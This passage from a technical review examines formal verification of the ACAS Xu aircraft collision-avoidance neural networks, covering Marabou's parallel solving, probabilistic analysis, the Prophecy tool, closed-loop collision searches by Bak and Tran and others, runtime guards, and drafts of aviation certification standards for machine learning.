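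These are wall-clock times for many parallel jobs, compared with a single Reluplex run. Gopinath and colleagues do not report the number of jobs or the total computing time. Their server had eight cores, so parallelism alone could account for a speedup from 5 hours to 1.5. They also did not test whether dividing the region into arbitrary boxes, without activation patterns, would have worked as well. Today's best verifiers prove property 6 in under two minutes without learned patterns.

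### Parallel solving

In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) studied whether to split a verification query by dividing the input ranges or by fixing neurons as on or off. Păsăreanu and Gopinath were co-authors, as were several of the people behind Reluplex. Their algorithm, Split-and-Conquer, is part of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and can break a query into independent parts in either way. It chooses which neuron to split on and which case to try first using the neuron's polarity, which measures how far its possible values lean positive or negative. They found that the techniques helped on both existing and new benchmarks.

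*Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes how the solver keeps dividing the work so that idle processors always have something to do. By default, it splits on the inputs when there are ten or fewer, and on neurons otherwise. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so Marabou splits their input region by default. The Marabou team also entered the ACAS Xu benchmark, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

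### Measuring how much of the input space gets each advisory

When a proof attempt ends in a counterexample, it does not show whether the network fails at a single point or across a tenth of the region. Converse, Filieri and colleagues built SpaceScanner to measure this, again using activation patterns (*Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, 2020). Păsăreanu, Converse and colleagues used ACAS Xu as the case study in *On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks* (2020).

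SpaceScanner runs the network on sample inputs and records their activation patterns, skipping any it has already recorded. For each new pattern, it combines the linear conditions that define the pattern's input region with the conditions for the network to select a particular advisory, then computes the volume of the resulting region. If all inputs are equally likely, that volume divided by the volume of the whole domain is the probability that an input falls in the region. For other distributions, SpaceScanner divides the domain into cells and weights each one.

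The tool gives a guaranteed range for the share of the domain where the network gives a particular advisory, and the range narrows as the tool explores more patterns. Suppose the patterns found so far cover 95% of the domain, including 3% of the whole domain where the network advises weak left. The network could advise weak left in all of the unexplored 5% or none of it, so the true share is between 3% and 8%.

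In this analysis, which Păsăreanu summarised in her talk, COC was more robust than most of the turning advisories. She added that ordinary random sampling gave similar results but missed some cases where the chance of a wrong advisory was above zero. These findings come from a narrow test, which Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) repeated in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* with 25 reference inputs, varying only the distance and bearing, by up to 5%.

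Boetius and colleagues' tool took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner. It uses bound propagation, like most leading verifiers, and does not list activation patterns. Larger regions are still difficult. When *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) compared tools on the region of property 2, where all five inputs vary, a branch-and-bound method timed out on every ACAS Xu instance.

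### The 2025 version of Prophecy

The original Prophecy was a prototype whose users had to edit its code for each new task and pass the rules to the solver themselves. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that automates this work with three commands: one learns rules, one proves them with Marabou, and one uses them to monitor a network while it runs. Rules can now also set a threshold for a neuron's value, such as "neuron 7 is at most 1,388.8", whereas in the 2019 version they could only require a neuron to be on or off.

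The new proof procedure takes the rule with the most support and finds the smallest and largest value of each input, and of each neuron in the layer, among the known inputs that satisfy the rule. Marabou then searches within those limits for a counterexample. The procedure's weakness is that a successful proof covers only the range of the known data, and inputs outside that range may also satisfy the rule.

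If this search fails, the tool fixes the layer's values to those of one known input and tries again, and finally fixes the inputs as well. Both fallbacks are trivial because the output of such a network depends only on the values at any one layer. Once those are fixed, the output is the one already known for that input. The 2019 fallback fixed only which neurons were on or off, so the proof still had to cover a whole region.

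On a network that classifies handwritten digits, Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5, with a support of 4,332 images, at the first attempt. With a rule for the digit 2, Marabou ruled out six of the nine wrong digits and timed out on the other three, which gives a partial guarantee like DeepSafe's targeted robustness.

Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. They recorded 263,168 neuron values for each of 497 pictures of cars and trucks, and learned rules to predict whether CLIP would classify a picture correctly. They consider the results promising, but the main rule for correct classification was right for only 67% of the test pictures it matched. Their figures imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test pictures correctly, which is also 67%, so the rule did no better than assuming that CLIP is always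 right. They report no proofs for CLIP.

ACAS Xu now appears only as a worked example in the appendix. The example has 288,165 training inputs and 96,056 test inputs. Their total, 384,221, matches the number in the 2019 study, so the data are almost certainly the same. Prophecy learns threshold rules at one layer and keeps the rule with the most support for each advisory. Gopinath and colleagues give the command for proving the COC rule but don't report whether the proof succeeded or how long it took.

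## What the proofs mean for safe flight and for certification

In 2018 it looked as though aircraft might one day fly with the ACAS Xu networks. Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote that year that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, was "currently exploring" a version of ACAS Xu that used the 45 networks. The FAA had sponsored the compression work. It also part-funded DeepSafe, along with NASA, the National Science Foundation and Intel. NASA Ames ran SafeDNN, the wider project on making systems with neural networks safe and robust.

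### The adopted system uses tables

In December 2020, RTCA, a US organisation that writes avionics standards, published the standard for ACAS Xu as DO-386, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020). Its European counterpart, EUROCAE (2020), published it as ED-275. The scope statement of the standard's volume on algorithms refers to lookup tables and does not mention neural networks, so the adopted system almost certainly uses tables.

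The networks would have been a small part of the system in any case. One module of ACAS Xu tracks nearby aircraft, and another resolves threats, using one set of logic for climbs and descents and another for turns. The 45 networks replace only the table that the turn logic uses.

NASA tested ACAS Xu on its Ikhana drone in 2014, about two years before anyone published a neural network compression of the system's table, so the test must have used the table. Some papers on the networks mention ACAS Xu's flight tests in a way that suggests the networks flew. In 2020, Irfan and colleagues wrote that the table version of ACAS sXu, the related system for small drones, had flown and that a flight with networks was planned.

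### Why a proof about one output does not rule out a collision

The ten properties, DeepSafe's regions and Prophecy's rules are all open-loop properties, meaning claims about a single network output for a given set of inputs. Collision avoidance is a closed-loop property because it depends on how an encounter unfolds as the ownship follows one advisory after another.

An intruder that comes into range 60,000 feet away may take a minute to arrive, and the system issues about 60 advisories in that time. Each turn changes the bearing and relative heading that go into the next calculation, and the choice of network can change too. A proof about one region of one network covers at most a short stretch of this sequence. Advice that is consistent in every region the aircraft passes through could still lead to a collision if it is poor. A wrong advisory can be harmless if the system corrects it a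 second later.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the closed-loop behaviour of the 45 networks. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. Their assumptions favour the system:

- The sensors are perfect.
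- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed. It follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and flies straight under COC.

A real system has to cope with noise, delays and intruders that turn, so it should at least be safe under these conditions.

Starting from every possible encounter and simulating forwards would take far too long, because few encounters end in a collision. Bak and Tran start from the collisions and work backwards:

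1. They divide all the collision states into small pieces by position, heading, speeds and last advisory. With a coarse grid there are 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For each piece, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This calculation is exact, because motion at a fixed turn rate follows linear equations.
3. They round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on each grid point. If no network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision, they discard the point.
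4. They repeat this from the points that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that piece. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found an encounter that starts out of range and ends in a collision.

Because the analysis rounds the networks' inputs, a proof of safety applies only to a system that rounds them in the same way. When the search finds a collision, Bak and Tran replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the replay doesn't end in a collision, they make the grid finer and search again.

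The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advises a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way, and the aircraft end up 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

In another, worse case, the system causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the ownship, flying at 114, is already moving away from the intruder's path. If the ownship flew straight, the aircraft would pass about 4,300 feet apart. Instead, the networks advise a weak right turn 47 times in a row, which brings the ownship back into the intruder's path, and the distance falls to 254 feet. Studies of collision avoidance usually compare the number of collisions with and without the system, so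 a system can do well by that measure and still cause a few collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

These intruders are flying at about the speed of sound, faster than airliners normally cruise. But Bak and Tran also found a collision at ordinary speeds, 111 feet per second for the ownship and 390 for the intruder. Shortly before the collision, the advice changes from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. At that point the bearing θ jumps from −π to π, which represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. A local robustness proof would not have detected this problem, since the neighbourhood of an input near −π does not include inputs near π.

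They proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. However, few unmanned aircraft fly that fast, and there was a counterexample at 964 feet per second, though a marginal one, with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in half a second, between two checks. The proof may miss few such collisions, because a slightly different starting position would often make the same collision coincide with a check, but it does not rule them out.

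Random simulation also finds such collisions, but only those that are easier to find. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions in each batch of 1.5 million random same-altitude encounters, or about one in 88,000. (They describe the intruder as slow and the ownship as fast, but in their data the intruder averaged 998 feet per second and the ownship 133.) The fastest ownship in these collisions flew at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a same-altitude collision with the ownship at 882. Neither method measures the risk in real traffic, because the speeds and directions are not distributed as they are in real encounters.

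Bak and Tran do not explain why their title says "early prototype", but the system in the 2020 standard is a later version, so the collisions do not show that it is unsafe. The collisions also do not show that the compression is at fault, because Bak and Tran did not replay the encounters with the original table, which may have the same problems.

### A safe result for small drones

Irfan and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result for ACAS sXu. Every network they tested had counterexamples to local robustness, but they showed that the networks still avoid collisions, at least under certain assumptions.

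The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 34.6 million cells and marked every cell where an intruder might be when the countdown starts. For each marked cell, the verifier ReluVal worked out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it. They then marked every cell the intruder could be in one second later, and repeated this until the aircraft lost vertical separation. If no collision cell is marked at the end, the system is safe. However, the method also marks some cells that no real encounter reaches, so a marked collision cell may be a false alarm. A coarser grid of 6.86 million cells had been inconclusive for this reason.

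The main analysis assumes that the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate. Irfan and colleagues then allowed both aircraft small errors in their turn rates, and ran the same analysis on the original table. The smallest horizontal distances they could guarantee were:

| Turn-rate error (degrees per second) | Networks | Score table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 feet | 781 feet |
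| 0.1 | 819 feet | 410 feet |
| 0.2 | 475 feet | 280 feet |

A figure below 500 feet means the proof failed, but it does not show that a collision is possible. The networks did better than the table here, but all of these figures are cautious lower limits, so the actual distances could rank the other way. When both aircraft started at the same altitude, the proof for the networks held even with an error of 0.5 degrees per second.

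The result assumes fixed speeds of 186 feet per second for the ownship and 142 for the intruder. The sXu networks accept intruder speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, and the analysis did not cover encounters between a slow ownship and a fast intruder, which accounted for most of the collisions Bak and Tran found. The model also gives the ownship a slight advantage because it makes strong turns at 3.5 degrees per second, while the advisory calls for 3.

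The two studies agree at similar speeds. When Bak and Tran fixed the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, they proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in about a minute. The range of speeds probably explains most of the difference between the two results, though the networks also differ. The sXu networks are smaller, come from a different table and take the intruder's position as x and y coordinates, so their inputs do not jump when the intruder passes behind the ownship.

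Irfan and colleagues conclude that networks can be safe without being locally robust everywhere. This is plausible, because one bad advisory among dozens of good ones rarely changes the outcome of an encounter. But they measured robustness across all speeds and safety at only one pair of speeds, so the robustness failures may lie mostly in encounters that the safety proof does not cover. Bak and Tran did not measure robustness, but their tail-chase collision shows why robustness would not be enough. It happened even though the advice was consistent, with 47 identical advisories in a row.

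### Contracts and runtime guards

Păsăreanu and colleagues had recognised in 2018 that proofs about a network do not settle whether the whole system is safe. They call DeepSafe's evidence conditional, because it holds only inside the proved regions, and they propose to connect it to the rest of the system by assume-guarantee reasoning. In its simplest form, the rule is:

M₁ ⊨ A → P

M₂ ⊨ A

therefore M₁ ∥ M₂ ⊨ P

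Here ⊨ means "satisfies" and M₁ ∥ M₂ is the system made up of parts M₁ and M₂. If M₁ has property P whenever assumption A holds, and M₂ ensures that A holds, the whole system has property P. (The paper prints P instead of A in the second line, but its explanation requires A.) Each part can then have its own proof, with whichever tool suits it, and nobody has to analyse the whole system at once.

For ACAS Xu, M₂ could be a network and M₁ the two aircraft. Take the region R from the contract quoted earlier, in which the network always advises COC:

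- A is the claim that the advisory is COC whenever the encounter is in R. DeepSafe has proved this.
- P is the claim that an encounter in R will, one second later, be in another proved region, R′.
- A → P is then a claim about how aircraft move. Someone has to show that one second of flight under COC always leads from R to R′.

The last step needs an assumption about the ownship, because COC leaves it free to manoeuvre. Bak and Tran assume that it flies straight. A proof for a whole encounter would need a chain of such steps, from when the intruder comes into range until the aircraft have safely passed each other. Many of the steps would involve a different network, since τ counts down and the previous advisory changes. The proved regions lie in a small part of one network's input space, so the chain would soon reach inputs that no proof covers. Păsăreanu and colleagues did not attempt a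 proof for a whole encounter. They illustrate the rule with a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red.

For inputs outside the proved regions, Păsăreanu and her colleagues propose runtime guards, which monitor the inputs and trigger a fail-safe action when no contract applies. Checking whether an input is in a given region takes only a few additions and subtractions. Choosing the fail-safe action is harder. An aircraft cannot brake to a stop as a car can, and COC (clear of conflict) is no safer than a turn if a collision is coming. Falling back on the full table would require the memory that the networks were supposed to save.

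A group in Toulouse has worked on a compromise, a hybrid design in which a safety net takes over where the networks copy the table badly (Pagetti, 2023). If the safety net only has to store those parts of the table, the design could keep most of the memory saving. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* also presents a hybrid design as a way to compress the table and still have a system that a regulator could certify.

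Păsăreanu's group later studied whole-system safety in an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off, and a controller corrects the course. Because nobody can write contracts that cover every possible image, in 2023 the group replaced the camera and network with a small model of how often the network makes each kind of error on test images, and calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. They also used the controller and the safety requirement to compute a condition that the network's outputs must satisfy, which a monitor can check during taxiing. The probability is reliable only if the test images are representative, but the condition does not depend on the test images or on which network the system uses.

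### What certification asks for

Conventional certification relies on tracing each piece of software to a requirement. Engineers can do this with code that people wrote, but not with a network's 13,305 trained parameters. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, safety assurance for such systems cannot rely on traditional methods.

SAE International, a US-based standards organisation, and EUROCAE are writing a new standard to fill this gap. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft to the FAA, the standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into service. The ACAS Xu networks meet both conditions, but the draft also excludes the functions with the most serious safety effects, those above level C. Aviation grades the rigour of development from level A,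 for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for those with no effect on safety, as The Air Current explains. Developers must assess the hazards of the whole function before they can use the standard. A collision-avoidance system could easily end up above level C, and proofs about its networks would not change that.

The draft also differs from DeepSafe in how it treats errors. It sets requirements for performance and data quality, and allows some errors below a threshold. The borderline counterexamples that the ACAS Xu experts dismissed would then count towards an error rate, and developers would have to justify the limit. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies arguments based on the committee's work to ACAS Xu. The target date for the standard was June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026, with the supporting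 document on use cases to follow in 2027.

The European regulator, EASA, is writing its own rules. According to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), EASA published a first proposal in November 2025 for systems that assist people or work with them, and plans a second for particular areas of aviation. An unmanned aircraft that turns without waiting for a pilot probably belongs in a further category, "advanced automation". EASA (2026) first covered that category in a draft guidance paper, which was open for comments until August 2026.

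In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace found that formal methods can provide evidence for some of the objectives in this guidance, including stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They tested this on a network that estimates how long a bearing will last, for use in maintenance on the ground, where a mistake is much less dangerous than in collision avoidance.

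Recent FAA research goes further. Paul, Prince and colleagues, in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), develop a safety argument for a learned system at design assurance level A, the highest. One of them, Baoluo Meng, also worked on the sXu study. Another FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), names collision avoidance as a promising use but finds that certification will need new standards specific to AI. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the learned component during flight and a backup can take over, much as Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed in 2018.
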